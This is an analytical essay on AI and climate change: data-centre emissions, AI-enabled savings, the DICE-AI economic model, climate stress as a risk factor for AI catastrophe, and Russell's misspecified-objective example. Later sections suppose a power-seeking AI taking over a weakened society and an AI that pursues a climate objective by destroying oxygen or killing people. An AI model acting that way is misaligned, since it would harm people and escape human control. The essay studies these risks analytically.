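*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) lists environmental harm among six catastrophic risks from AI, alongside engineered weapons and loss of control. In Chin's account, the harm comes from the energy data centres use, whatever the AI inside them can do, and its victims include people with no part in the business. He compares it to the refrigerator gases that damaged the ozone layer. He is right that the harm falls on outsiders, and a small share of a very large harm can still mean many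 deaths. But those gases were a main cause of ozone loss, whereas data centres cause about 1% of carbon dioxide emissions, so at anything like their present size they cannot turn a tolerable climate into a catastrophic one.

### Gas or clean power

The emissions data centres add depend on which power plants supply them. In 2025 the IEA expected renewables to meet half of the growth in their demand, with natural gas leading among plants that can run at any hour, according to Invezz's *Data centres on track to outpace Japan’s electricity usage by 2030* (2025). This is consistent with the newer figures, in which emissions rise by roughly 125 million tonnes between 2025 and 2030 while electricity use rises by 515 TWh. That is 0.24 kg per extra kilowatt-hour, about half the world average. The figure is low partly because the power supplied to existing data centres also becomes cleaner.

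Average emissions figures can fail to show what data centres add, though. If a technology company contracts to buy the output of an existing wind farm, it can report clean electricity, but the farm's previous customers now draw on whatever plant has spare capacity, often one that burns gas. The company lowers emissions only if it pays for a wind farm that nobody would otherwise have built. If gas plants supplied all 515 TWh of the growth, they would emit about 230 million tonnes a year, and coal plants would emit about twice as much.

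Because grid connections are slow, some developers in the United States plan to bypass the grid and burn gas on site. The IEA estimates that 15–27 gigawatts of onsite gas power may supply data centres by 2030, mostly in the United States, and satellite images show land clearing or construction at about a fifth of the American projects. If that capacity ran continuously and emitted 0.45 kg per kilowatt-hour, it would emit 60–105 million tonnes a year. TRT Haber's *Uluslararası Enerji Ajansı uyardı*, a Turkish broadcaster's report on the same *World Energy Outlook*, attributes the projected 70% rise in emissions to the United States and China turning to fossil fuels to power AI.

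Gas plants can run for 30 years or more, so plants that companies rush to build now could still be emitting in the 2050s. Even at the top of the IEA's range, 30 years of emissions would add only 0.0014°C of warming. Companies rushing to secure power are also paying for cleaner technology. One data-centre operator recently signed up for the largest battery project yet by energy capacity, four times the size of the previous record. If such orders make long-lasting batteries cheaper, they could prevent more emissions than the gas plants cause, but nobody can measure that yet.

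### Emissions that AI could help avoid

In the best-known estimate, Nicholas Stern and colleagues (*Green and intelligent*, 2025) calculated that AI could cut yearly emissions from electricity, meat and dairy, and light road vehicles by 3.2–5.4 billion tonnes by 2035, or 14–24% of what those sectors would otherwise emit. The IEA's 2025 scenario of wide adoption has a much smaller cut of 1.4 billion tonnes in 2035, and leaves out any breakthroughs that AI might bring about. Ye and colleagues list both estimates alongside smaller ones, such as a reduction of about 21 million tonnes in China in 2023 from AI that manages 5G phone masts.

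On these numbers, AI could avoid at least four times as much in emissions as data centres are forecast to produce in 2035. The savings are only a potential, however, and depend on factories, grid operators and building managers adopting the tools, which is happening slowly. Energy companies surveyed by the IEA named a lack of digital skills as the largest barrier. Open-data policies cover only 10% of the world's electricity consumption, which makes it hard to train a system to manage the rest. The agency now estimates that, if these barriers are overcome, well-documented uses of AI could save more than 13 exajoules of energy by 2035, or 3% of the world's final energy consumption. In 2025 it forecast that data centres would use 1,200 TWh of electricity in 2035, about a third as much.

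The emissions reductions associated with AI so far are much smaller than the potential ones. Ye and colleagues cite a 2024 statistical analysis by Wang and others, in which a 1% increase in AI was associated with a 0.0081% fall in carbon emissions. At that rate, doubling the use of AI would cut emissions by about half a per cent. This analysis may be a poor guide to the effects of tools that hardly existed when the data were collected.

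Research on this subject also tends to report benefits. Luna Carmeno, Domingos and O'Neill (2026), in *The impacts of artificial intelligence on environmental sustainability and human well-being*, reviewed 1,291 studies, including 523 on the environment, and judged 82% of these 523 to be positive about AI's effects. That share mostly reflects what researchers chose to study. Most of the environmental studies examined a single application, often one that engineers had designed to save energy, and 92% of these were positive. Only 11% of the environmental studies considered wider effects on the economy and behaviour, and barely half of those were positive.

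### Oil, gas and rebound effects

Some applications of AI raise emissions. Oil companies use AI to interpret seismic surveys, choose where to drill and keep wells running, which makes oil cheaper to produce. In 2019 Microsoft announced that its data and machine-learning tools could help ExxonMobil increase output in the Permian Basin, in Texas and New Mexico, by as much as 50,000 barrels a day by 2025. Burning a barrel releases about 0.43 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so that much extra oil would emit nearly 8 million tonnes a year. The net increase would be smaller, because more oil lowers the price and some other producers then pump less. If half of the new oil replaced other oil, the net increase would be about 4 million tonnes a year.

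That is one contract, and no full count of such production exists. By the same arithmetic, AI would have to raise world oil output by about 18 million barrels a day, nearly a fifth of the total, to cancel the IEA's 1.4 billion tonnes of savings. AI is unlikely to do that alone, since demand also limits output. But if companies achieve only some of the savings, the added extraction could still cancel a good part of them. Oil companies can also use AI to find methane leaks, and fixing those leaks would reduce emissions.

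Rebound effects reduce the savings further, because people use more of something when efficiency makes it cheaper. A self-driving car may burn less fuel per kilometre, but a commuter who can sleep on the way to work may move further out of town. Computing itself is an extreme case. If the energy per task fell tenfold in a year while AI-focused data centres used 50% more electricity, they did the equivalent of 15 times as much work.

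Adoption and rebound can be put into one sum:

net saving = potential × share adopted × (1 − rebound) − data-centre emissions

The IEA estimates that AI applications could save 1,400 million tonnes of emissions in 2035. If companies adopt half of the applications and rebound cancels half of the resulting savings, 350 million tonnes remain, equal to what the agency expects data centres to emit that year. Under Stern's higher estimates, the savings would still be well above those emissions. Whether computing and applications together raise or lower emissions therefore depends on how many of the applications companies adopt and how much of the savings rebound cancels, and neither share is known.

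Rebound is one of several indirect effects that Schön, Hoffmann and Becker (2025) examine in *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artficial Intelligence*, an assessment for the German Informatics Society. They define systemic risks as harms that come mainly from building AI into economies and infrastructure, and less from the resources it uses directly. In their account, a few powerful companies, weak regulation, commercial pressure and secrecy create the conditions for harm. Rebound effects then spread the harm, and so do path dependencies, in which early investments make later changes costly. One example is an oil field that AI keeps profitable for another decade. The resulting harms extend beyond climate to toxic waste, lost local knowledge and ecosystems less able to recover from shocks.

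Schön and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot reliably quantify these harms. Oil and gas is one of their three case studies, each based on only two interviews. Their work is more useful as a guide to what regulators should ask for. They want developers to assess a system's wider environmental effects before releasing it or building major infrastructure for it, and independent experts to check the results. Company reports already show why outside checks matter. Google's emissions in 2024 were 51% above their 2019 level despite more efficient equipment and larger purchases of renewable power. Such figures cover a company's own footprint but not the emissions that result from how customers use its AI.

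### How faster growth adds emissions

AI could add far more carbon dioxide by making the world richer. The IEA estimates that faster growth from AI would raise world energy demand by only 1–4% in 2035, because much of the growth would come in services and in rich countries, where extra income requires relatively little extra energy. Ye and colleagues look to 2100 and beyond and reach more worrying results.

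They started from DICE, the economist William Nordhaus's model of the climate and the economy. DICE treats the world as one economy, which produces goods from labour and capital (machines, buildings and other equipment). Production emits carbon dioxide, which warms the planet, and the warming destroys part of the output. In every five-year period, an imaginary planner divides the remaining output between consumption, investment and cutting emissions to make people as well off as possible over time.

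To this Ye and colleagues added an AI sector with its own capital and 0.3% of the world's workers. More AI output makes productivity grow faster, though the effect weakens as new ideas become harder to find. It also lets machines take over more tasks, which makes capital more valuable and encourages more investment. Some AI helps people adapt to climate change, for example through better flood forecasts. Emissions before any deliberate climate policy follow from the amount of capital:

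emissions = (1 − Ω) × (σ × K + σ_AI × K_AI)

Here K is ordinary capital, and K_AI is the AI sector's capital. Each σ is the carbon dioxide emitted per dollar of the corresponding capital, and both fall over time. Ω is the share of emissions that AI applications avoid. Ye and colleagues set Ω so that applications avoid 3 billion tonnes in 2035, between the IEA's and Stern's estimates, and capped it at 10%.

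Ye and colleagues ran the model for two futures. In the modest case, AI resembles earlier information technology. Income per person grows by about 2.1% a year, instead of slowing to 1.8% by 2100, and is 14% higher in 2100 than it would otherwise be. In the industrial-revolution case, growth climbs to 4.1% a year in 2100. They based this case on the first industrial revolution, which multiplied productivity growth in England by 2.5, and the next two, which roughly doubled growth in world income per person.

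The first results for both futures assume weak climate policy, with an average world carbon price that starts at $6 a tonne in 2020 and rises by 2.5% a year, to about $43 in 2100. Emissions in 2100 break down as follows, with savings calculated as the difference between each total and the sum of the other figures.

| Billion tonnes a year in 2100 | Modest case | Industrial-revolution case |
|---|---|---|
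| DICE without the extra AI | 61.8 | 61.8 |
| Added by a larger economy | 12.8 | 21.2 |
| Added by computing | 9.9 | 40.4 |
| Saved by applications | −8.3 | −12.3 |
| Total | 76.2 | 111.1 |

The modest case adds 0.1°C by 2100. The industrial-revolution case adds 0.8°C and brings warming to 4.2°C. The savings equal about 10% of emissions in both columns, so applications have reached the cap that Ye and colleagues set. A simple estimate based on warming per tonne also gives about 0.8°C for the industrial-revolution case, assuming the extra emissions grow steadily from zero today to 49 billion tonnes in 2100. For the modest case, the same method gives about 0.2°C rather than 0.1°C, probably because it ignores the emissions that applications save in the early decades.

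Under weak policy, warming in the model peaks after 2100, at 5.4°C without the extra AI, 6.4°C in the modest case and 6.9°C in the industrial-revolution case. These temperatures follow from the model's assumptions and require people to keep emitting at high rates for a long time.

Ye and colleagues also asked how much more AI applications would have to reduce emissions for AI to add none overall. AI would have to cut the carbon dioxide emitted per dollar of world output by about 28% in the modest case and about 90% in the industrial-revolution case. They compare the 90% cut to moving the world in 2050 from Pakistan's level to Sweden's. Declines of these sizes took 4 and 26 years, respectively, in a country such as Sweden, which had effective carbon taxes. Even the top of Stern's range, 24% in a few sectors, would fall short of the 28% target. The 90% figure is hard to reconcile with the totals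 for 2100, when a cut of about half would be enough. Presumably the largest cut is needed earlier, while AI investment is surging.

### What a carbon price or a 2°C limit changes

The same two futures look very different under stronger policy. Ye and colleagues tested a carbon price that makes people as well off as possible in the model, and a firm 2°C limit on warming.

| Highest warming this century | Without the extra AI | Modest case | Industrial-revolution case |
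|---|---|---|---|
| Weak policy | 3.4°C | 3.5°C | 4.2°C |
| Best carbon price | 2.6°C | 2.8°C | 3.3°C |
| 2°C limit | 2.0°C | 2.0°C | 2.0°C |

The optimal carbon price reaches $105 a tonne in 2050 in both AI cases. By 2100 it is $291 in the modest case and $557 in the industrial-revolution case, high enough to end net emissions. The planet still warms by 3.3°C in that case, because the planner weighs climate damage against the cost of cutting emissions and accepts some warming.

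Stronger policy also preserves more of AI's economic benefits. Under weak policy, AI's climate costs cancel about a fifth of its benefits in the modest case and a quarter in the industrial-revolution case. With a 2°C limit, they cancel 11% and 3% respectively. In the model, the planner also invests more in AI under the limit (12.7% of world output by 2100, against 5.1% under weak policy) because a less damaged economy gives a better return.

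That last result depends on a planner who foresees climate damage and invests accordingly. Real companies build data centres for profit and give little weight to future floods and heatwaves. Without a carbon price, they may invest more in AI than the planner would, and emit more.

### Weak points in the model

The baseline is high, with emissions reaching 61.8 billion tonnes in 2100, over 40% above today's, though world emissions have nearly stopped growing. UNEP puts the chance of exceeding the resulting 3.4°C of warming at only one in ten under present policies. In 2025 the IEA projected almost 3°C of warming under policies already in force, with carbon dioxide from energy staying near 38 billion tonnes a year, according to RiEnergia, an Italian energy journal. In its 2026 outlook, the IEA puts warming at 2.4°C or more and suggests that world carbon dioxide emissions may have peaked in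 2025, according to *IEA* (Evans, 2026), an article on the climate news site Carbon Brief.

Economic growth from AI causes less warming when the baseline is cleaner, because each extra dollar of output produces less carbon dioxide. If world emissions stayed at 43 billion tonnes and AI's additions shrank in proportion, the industrial-revolution case would add roughly 0.6°C instead of 0.8°C. Warming in 2100 would then be about 3.4°C, the top of Climate Action Tracker's range for present policies.

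The treatment of energy is probably a bigger weakness. The DICE-AI model has no power stations, solar panels or fuel prices. Instead, Ye and colleagues set in advance how much carbon dioxide each dollar of capital emits. They assume that the AI sector at first gets cleaner 3.4 times as fast as the rest of the economy, but that this advantage fades by 2050 and both then improve at the same pace. AI's computing alone therefore emits 40 billion tonnes a year in 2100 in the industrial-revolution case, almost as much as all human activity today. Data centres run mainly on electricity, which is among the easiest parts of the economy to make clean. A world rich enough to build so many of them could probably afford to power them without coal and gas.

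The starting figure for AI's emissions is also doubtful. Ye and colleagues assign the AI sector 220 million tonnes in 2020, based on estimates for all data centres, most of which then did other work such as storing files and streaming video. They divide this by $0.95 trillion of AI capital, which they estimate from investment in AI companies. The ratio therefore compares emissions from all data centres with AI capital alone, and the huge computing emissions projected for 2100 depend on it.

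The model also conflicts with the IEA's view of growth. The IEA expects energy demand to rise by less than income when growth comes from AI, but in the model's modest case, the larger economy raises emissions in 2100 by 21% while income per person rises by 14% before climate damage. Ye and colleagues' assumption has some basis, since automation replaces workers with machines that need power. But most AI so far does its work on computers, and its energy use elsewhere will depend on how quickly robots spread.

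Other assumptions make the model too mild. Ye and colleagues treat the industrial-revolution case as an upper bound, but an economy in which machines build more machines might grow much faster, and its waste heat could then matter as well. Their estimate of climate damage is also low. Before any adaptation, the share of world output lost at a warming of T degrees is

damage = 0.003467 × T²

The model's damage formula puts the loss at 3.1% of world output at 3°C of warming, 6.1% at 4.2°C and 16.5% at 6.9°C. In the model, AI can eventually remove up to 42% of this loss. In a breakdown behind the 3°C estimate, catastrophes account for a loss of only 0.24% of world output, while studies of harvests suggest that at 4°C maize crops could often fail in several major exporting countries at once. The formula leaves out the export bans, famines or wars that could follow, and welfare in the model depends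 only on how much people consume.

In the industrial-revolution case, the best carbon price would hold warming this century to 2.0°C under a harsher damage formula from a review of other research, but would let it reach 4.5°C under a milder one. With the harsher formula and weak policy, even the modest case would leave people worse off, because the climate costs would slightly exceed AI's benefits. DICE-AI can therefore help estimate how much warming AI might add, but not how close that warming would bring the world to a global catastrophe.

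### AI or climate policy as the cause

In the industrial-revolution case, removing the extra AI would lower warming in 2100 from 4.2°C to 3.4°C. Keeping the AI but adopting a 2°C limit would lower it to 2.0°C, a reduction nearly three times as large. The IEA similarly finds that, over the next decade, energy policies and technologies affect energy demand much more than any growth AI is likely to bring.

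AI adds 0.8°C of warming when carbon prices are low but none under an effective carbon limit, so the damage from an AI boom depends mostly on the rules governments set before and during it. In Ye and colleagues' model, the same is true of ordinary economic growth. A boom from any other invention would do similar harm if it brought as much capital and used the same kind of energy.

AI still affects the outcome. Ye and colleagues impose the 2°C limit in their model, whereas real governments have to raise carbon prices and win elections. Holding to the limit takes a carbon price of $222 a tonne in 2050 without the extra AI, and $677 in the industrial-revolution case. The share of emissions the world would have to avoid by then also rises from 55% to 72%. Faster growth would provide more money for these cuts, but they would have to happen sooner. The average carbon price that Ye and colleagues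 assume under weak policy is only about $7 a tonne today.

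## Climate change as a source of instability while AI is developed

Climate change could make an AI catastrophe more likely, even if AI added nothing to global warming. Governments decide what safety rules AI companies must follow, how far armies may rely on AI, and whether to share safety information with rivals. A government struggling with failed harvests and angry voters may make these decisions badly. The evidence for this chain of events gets weaker with each step.

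| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Warming damages harvests, displaces people and raises the cost of disasters | Strong for harvests, less certain for displacement |
| These losses cause conflict, weaken states and spread distrust | Moderate for conflict within poor countries, thin elsewhere |
| Strained states cooperate less on AI, use it more in their armies and hand decisions to it sooner | Conjecture |
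| Those choices make an AI catastrophe more likely | Argument from plausible mechanisms |

The evidence for the first step comes mainly from harvest records and the World Bank's migration models. Stauffer, Kirsch-Wood and colleagues (2023) connect such losses to other dangers in *Hazards with Escalation Potential*, a briefing for the UN's disaster-risk office. They argue, from reasoning rather than measurement, that climate change makes essential systems costlier to maintain and leaves societies less able to deal with unrelated risks. They also asked disaster specialists which of 302 listed hazards could grow into a global catastrophe, and respondents pointed out that the list lacked both climate change and AI.

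### Climate and armed conflict

Researchers have measured the effect of climate on violence but disagree about its size. For *Climate as a risk factor for armed conflict* (2019), Mach, Kraan and colleagues assembled 11 leading scholars who had reached different conclusions in their own work. Each gave a six-to-eight-hour interview, and the group then discussed the answers for two days. They considered only organised armed conflict within countries.

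All 11 experts agreed that climate had affected such conflict over the past century. Their best estimates of the share of conflict risk influenced by climate ranged from 3% to 20%. They ranked climate low among 16 possible causes, far below poverty, weak government, inequality between groups and a recent history of violence. They also rated its influence the most uncertain of the 16.

On average, the scholars thought climate had substantially raised the risk in 5% of conflicts so far. They put the probability of a substantial increase in conflict risk at 13% with 2°C of warming and 26% with 4°C, assuming societies stay as they are today. Individual answers for 4°C ranged from 10% to 50%. The 2°C figure is more relevant to the next few decades, since present policies would lead to about 2°C of warming around 2060.

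Statistical studies estimate how large the increase might be. In *Quantifying the influence of climate on human conflict* (2013), the economists Solomon Hsiang, Marshall Burke and Edward Miguel combined 60 studies. They measured changes in climate in standard deviations, which reflect how much a place's climate normally varies. A shift of one standard deviation towards heat or extreme rainfall came with 14% more conflict between groups. The same economists, joined by Ferguson, repeated the analysis with 80 studies in *New Evidence on the Economics of Climate and Conflict* (2024) and found a smaller effect. *Climate change and conflict*, by Burke, Hsiang and Miguel, estimates that the change in climate expected by 2050 would increase group conflict by 4.9–9.8%.

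*Does climate change cause conflict*, from the IGC, a research centre on economic development, puts the underlying figure at about 2.5% for a "moderate worsening" of the climate, and notes that many regions face two to four times that much warming. If a moderate worsening means one standard deviation, as those multiples suggest, the estimate has fallen by more than four fifths since 2013. Burke and colleagues describe the new estimates as only "somewhat smaller".

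The choice of statistical method can also determine whether an effect appears. Palandri, Concha Larrauri and colleagues (2025), in *A multilevel Bayesian approach to climate-fueled migration and conflict*, analysed temperature extremes and conflict in Somalia. Under the usual method, which assumes that heat has the same effect in every region and that the errors follow a bell curve, heat appeared to increase conflict overall. But the data were counts of events, which rarely follow a bell curve. When the team used a model suited to counts and let the effect vary between regions, the overall effect disappeared. Heat was still associated with more conflict in a few southern regions, but elsewhere the effect was negative or very uncertain. The new model was also better at predicting data it had not been fitted to. A result from one country does not overturn 80 studies, but the usual method is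 common throughout this field.

Rice University's *Climate patterns may shape where violent conflict risks are amplified* describes a study by Tyler Bagwell, Sylvia Dee and Frederi Viens that used natural swings in the climate to examine the risk of conflict. The study covered 555 armed conflicts from 1950 to 2023, according to Table.Media's *Climate fluctuations* (2026). Inside Climate News reports in *Some Climate Shocks Can Increase the Likelihood of War* that the risk was generally higher during El Niño than during La Niña, the opposite phase, when the Pacific is cool. The effect differed between regions. An El Niño is under way now, so the finding is relevant to the coming year. It is a weaker guide to 2050, because people will have had decades to adapt to slow warming but will also have suffered decades of damage.

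Recent conflict totals add little to this evidence, because two trends can easily rise together without one causing the other. The Joint Research Centre's *Evidence, pathways, and knowledge gaps* (2026) reports 61 civil and interstate conflicts in 2024, the most ever recorded, and the past ten years were the warmest on record.

### Do researchers study the wrong places?

Critics say researchers mostly study places already at war, particularly in Africa, and neglect places that have severe droughts and floods but stay peaceful. Someone who looks only at wars will often find that a drought came first. The drought that preceded Syria's civil war also struck Jordan, which remained at peace.

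Levy (2018), in *Sampling bias does not exaggerate climate-conflict claims*, accepts that the sample is biased but denies that this inflates the results. He argues that a more representative sample could just as well reveal a stronger link between climate and conflict, and that correcting this kind of bias usually increases estimates. He also points out that two studies the critics cited as examples found little or no role for climate. One examined land disputes in Mali, and the other compared two parts of the Middle East with similar climate stress but different outcomes.

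Levy is right that the bias alone does not show whether the estimates are too high or too low. But the bias still limits what anyone can learn from them, because a researcher who rarely studies peaceful places cannot explain what kept them peaceful. This is a serious gap for AI, since the countries that build the most advanced systems are mostly rich and have had no recent civil war.

### From weak states to dangerous AI

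Most advanced AI models come from the United States and China. Neither country has the poverty and weak government that the experts in Mach's study considered the main causes of civil conflict. A drought that starts a rebellion in the Sahel might kill thousands of people but barely affect how an American company tests its next model. Climate stress would have to affect AI development in some other way, such as through rivalry between major powers, strained public budgets or voters' distrust.

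Climate change could cause instability through food trade. Mach and colleagues mention that a country that bans food exports after a crop failure can cause instability elsewhere. Governments quarrelling over grain or migrants may be less willing to let each other's inspectors into their data centres. They may also prepare for war, which would give them a reason to adopt weapons that choose targets faster than a person can. An understaffed disaster agency might let an AI system decide who gets relief before anyone has tested the system properly.

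These examples are plausible, but the effect could also go the other way. Scarcity sometimes leads people to cooperate, as Mach and colleagues note, and a shock that weakens both sides in a dispute can push them to negotiate. An economic crisis might also leave companies with less money for data centres, which would slow AI development. On balance, climate stress probably makes AI harder to govern, though how much harder is a guess, because it takes up officials' time and money whether or not it leads to cooperation.

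Distrust may matter more than violence in rich countries. IGC says climate stress can erode trust in government and weaken institutions long before fighting starts, but it also says this needs more research.

### The polycrisis threat model

The term "polycrisis" usually refers to several world crises that make one another worse. *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) applies the idea to harms from AI alone. A threat model is an account of how something could lead to catastrophe. Bales, a philosopher at Oxford, sets aside the most dramatic possibilities by assuming that no government or company dominates the world, that change is slow enough for people to follow, and that no AI system pursues a limitless goal.

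The model consists of three claims. First, AI causes several separate harms, such as cyberattacks, disinformation, easier access to biological weapons, unemployment and concentrated wealth. Second, these harms interact, so they do much more damage together than the sum of what each would do alone. Third, the combined damage is large enough to cause an existential catastrophe.

Bales explains the interaction mainly through society's capacity to respond to problems, which AI could reduce in four ways:

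- Unemployment and inequality could create a large group of ambitious people with no route to power, who then try to overthrow those who have it.
- Repeated emergencies could use up money, staff and attention, as Covid did in British hospitals.
- Rich people could protect themselves with private hospitals and gated communities, which would leave the most powerful with the least reason to act.
- Disinformation could stop people from agreeing on what the problems are.

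A society weakened in these ways could lose control of its future in several ways. A few people or states might gain lasting control over everyone else. Control might gradually pass to AI systems, because any company or army that refused to delegate to them would lose to those that delegated. A power-seeking AI might also succeed in a takeover that a healthier society would have stopped.

Bales says his list of harms is incomplete and leaves out AI's effects on the climate. Adding those emissions would change little, since data centres cause only about 1% of the world's carbon dioxide emissions. Climate change fits the model better as an outside pressure that reduces the same capacity to respond. Floods and heatwaves draw on the same emergency budgets as cyberattacks. Climate change also widens inequality, because poor harvests raise food prices while the rich can pay for air conditioning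 and imported food. Arnscheidt and colleagues describe "simultaneous stresses", in which several pressures act on a system at once and help to produce a crisis. Climate change and AI could combine in this way even if neither worsened the other directly.

Bales claims only that his model is plausible enough to deserve more study. He concentrates on how things could go wrong, but acknowledges that AI might strengthen governments or that a frightening accident might lead to better regulation. The difficulty with extending the model to climate change is that, on this model, anything else that exhausts a government, such as public debt, an ageing population or a pandemic, would also make an AI catastrophe more likely. The model gives no reason to think that climate change matters more than these do.

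### How AI could undermine climate policy

The same mechanisms could make climate change worse. AI can cheaply produce false claims about a carbon tax or a wind farm and adapt them to each reader. By early 2025, text from language models was roughly as persuasive as text by people, according to the research Bales cites. If AI put many people out of work, voters might refuse any policy that raised fuel prices, and governments would have less tax revenue to compensate them. Concentrated wealth could leave climate decisions to people who can afford to escape the consequences. Bales also worries about AI systems that pursue easily measured targets. For example, an AI told to maximise economic output might favour a highly polluting industrial policy.

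There is little evidence that any of this has happened. Bales thinks disinformation campaigns had probably had little effect on elections by the time he wrote. Persuasive AI can also correct false beliefs. Bales cites a 2024 experiment by Thomas Costello and colleagues in which conversations with a chatbot durably reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories.

Delayed emissions cuts could still cause a lot of warming compared with AI's direct emissions. If political turmoil delayed cuts by five years, that would add about 0.1°C. A nine-month delay would add as much warming as powering data centres for 70 years at the level expected in 2030. An AI system that ran entirely on solar power could therefore cause more warming by creating political turmoil than the whole industry causes through its electricity use.

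In principle, climate change and AI could worsen each other in a loop. Warming could weaken governments, weak governments could lose control of AI, and AI could make climate policy harder. The loop would be slow because climate policy takes so long to affect the temperature.

### How much a risk factor could add

Even a weak link between climate change and AI risk could matter. For illustration, suppose AI has a 10% chance of causing human extinction and climate stress raises this to 11%, while climate change has a 0.1% chance of causing extinction without AI. Climate change would then add one percentage point of risk through AI, ten times as much as it adds directly.

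The general rule is:

added risk = AI risk × proportional increase from climate stress

If the direct risk from climate change is 0.1% and the AI risk is 10%, climate stress would match the direct risk by raising the AI risk by only a hundredth, from 10% to 10.1%. If the AI risk were 0.1%, raising it by a tenth would add just 0.01 percentage points, and the direct risk would be ten times larger. The comparison therefore depends heavily on the AI risk, and published estimates of that vary enormously. John Halstead's best guess for the direct climate risk was about a hundredth of the 0.1% assumed here.

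The increase of a tenth also needs checking. Suppose that, without climate stress, there is a 25% chance that the world will be badly unstable when AI becomes dangerous. Suppose the risk of extinction from AI is 16% in an unstable world and 8% in a stable one. The overall risk is:

0.25 × 16% + 0.75 × 8% = 10%

Burke and colleagues expect roughly 5–10% more group conflict by 2050. If climate change raised the probability of serious instability by the same proportion, that probability would rise from 25% to 26.25–27.5%, and the AI risk would rise to 10.1–10.2%. To add a full percentage point to the AI risk, climate change would have to raise the probability of instability by half, to 37.5%.

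The conflict research thus supports an effect about a tenth to a fifth as large as first assumed, and only if civil conflict in poor countries is a fair guide to instability among major powers. This effect, an extra 0.1–0.2 percentage points, would still equal or exceed the direct risk of 0.1%, mostly because the direct risk is so small.

### If advanced AI arrives soon

Timing is a more serious problem for anyone who uses this argument to support emissions cuts. If dangerous AI arrives within the next decade, the climate then will be nearly the same whatever governments do about emissions.

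The table compares constant emissions with a steady fall to zero by 2050. It generously assumes that climate stress adds the full percentage point to AI risk, and that this added risk shrinks in proportion to the warming avoided.

| Year advanced AI arrives | Warming avoided by then | AI risk avoided, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.01°C | 0.007 |
| 2035 | 0.04°C | 0.02 |
| 2040 | 0.09°C | 0.05 |
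| 2060 | 0.47°C | 0.23 |

If advanced AI arrives in 2035, the most ambitious climate policy would avoid about one fortieth of the risk that climate stress adds, because it would lower the temperature by only 0.04°C by then. Damage may rise faster than temperature, but no reasonable adjustment for this would make so small a difference important. Most of the benefit of emissions cuts comes later in the century, when they prevent heat deaths and crop failures whether or not AI is dangerous.

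The objection is weaker if the danger from AI lasts a long time. In Bales's model, harms build up over years or decades, and a society that survived the arrival of advanced AI in 2035 could still lose control of it in 2060. Climate politics can also affect relations between countries well before it affects the temperature. Two governments that cooperate on emissions may find it easier to negotiate about AI, and a trade war over carbon tariffs could make it harder.

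Protecting people from warming that has already happened would work much sooner than cutting emissions. Mach's experts estimated a 67% chance that investment in known remedies could reduce climate-related conflict risk for conflicts so far, and a 57% chance that it could in a world 4°C warmer. Burke and colleagues report that an Indian scheme guaranteeing paid work in rural areas weakened the link between monsoon rainfall and rebel violence. Irrigation in Indonesia had a similar effect because it made farmers' incomes less dependent on rain. In Mexico, cash payments to poor families weakened the link between heat and murder, but the link returned to its original strength over the next five years.

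## An AI given the task of repairing the climate

Some people hope that advanced AI will repair the climate, and a government struggling with rising temperatures might ask an AI system to do so. The best-known warning about such a request comes from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. In an example from his book *Human Compatible* (2019), people ask an AI system to reverse ocean acidification, which happens because seawater absorbs carbon dioxide. The system develops a catalyst that restores the water's chemistry through a rapid reaction between sea and air. The reaction also uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere, and everyone slowly suffocates.

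Russell retold the story in his 2021 Reith Lectures, which the BBC's *Nine Things You Should Know About AI* summarises. In this version, a future UN climate summit makes the request and tries to allow for the dangers of a narrow objective, but the oxygen still disappears.

### An objective with something missing

Nobody in the example wants to hurt anyone. *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024) quotes Russell's explanation, which is that a system maximising an objective will often push anything the objective omits to an extreme value. A small sum shows how. Suppose 100 units of some resource can go either to repairing the ocean (a) or to keeping the air breathable (b), and people value the result as

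value = ln(a) + ln(b), where a + b = 100

Because the values are logarithmic, the first units of each matter most, and lacking either one entirely is intolerable. The best split is 50 units each, with a value of 7.82. A system that counts only the ocean but stops at 60 units leaves people almost as well off, at 7.78. If it continues toward 100, the air's share approaches zero and the value falls without limit.

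*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021) generalizes this result and gives the exact conditions under which leaving anything out of an objective causes arbitrarily large harm. The harm is smaller if the objective covers the whole state of the world, or if people can revise it as they see the results.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, extend the argument to very capable systems. They consider objectives that score only outcomes, such as the acidity of the sea, and not how the system achieves them. A robot that moves at random falls over and does little harm, but a superintelligent robot that pursues a randomly chosen goal might rearrange the world into something people could not live in. Marklund and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a fixed objective of this kind leads to catastrophe unless its designers supply an impractically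 large amount of information about what people want. Much like stopping at 60 units, limiting the system's abilities by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and still produces useful results.

The proof assumes a system that knows its environment well and chooses whatever scores highest on one fixed objective. The main dispute is whether future AI will work this way. Companies run by people can already behave somewhat like this. Russell's *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* mentions the inventor Danny Hillis, who compares uncontrollable AI to fossil fuel companies that maximise profit at the expense of humanity's future.

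### Removing people to stop emissions

In a cruder version of the story, an AI told to stop carbon emissions kills the people who cause them. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) discusses a similar case, in which a system told to minimise human suffering concludes that without humans there would be no suffering. These failures are easier to prevent than the one in Russell's ocean example, because a rule against killing people would block the obvious plan. To prevent the ocean failure, the designers have to foresee a side effect that nobody has thought of.

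Killing everyone would also be a poor way to repair the climate. It would achieve the AI's objective only if that objective counted emissions and ignored temperature. Emissions would end, but the carbon dioxide already in the air would keep the planet warm for centuries. Temperatures might even rise at first, because the sulphur pollution that now reflects some sunlight would wash out of the air within weeks.

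### Testing the ocean example

Losing a quarter of the oxygen, as in Russell's example, would not kill everyone. Air at sea level would contain about as much oxygen as the air in Mexico City, where more than 20 million people live at 2,240 metres. La Paz, at about 3,600 metres, would have as little as a mountainside at 5,800 metres, higher than any permanent town. Highland cities would become unlivable, but most people live low enough to survive. A larger loss would kill everyone, so Russell could fix the example by changing the number.

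The chemistry is harder to repair. In their 1923 thermodynamics textbook, Gilbert Lewis and Merle Randall noted that, with a suitable catalyst, the air's oxygen and nitrogen would turn the oceans into dilute nitric acid. That would use up the oxygen but make the sea far more acidic.

A more realistic remedy is to spread crushed alkaline rock in the sea. A tonne of olivine, a common mineral, can bind at most about 1.25 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so offsetting one year's emissions would take about 35 billion tonnes, nearly four times the amount of coal people mine in a year. Olivine also contains nickel, which can poison sea life. An AI whose objective covered only acidity could therefore ruin fisheries, which would be a serious harm but a much smaller one than Russell describes.

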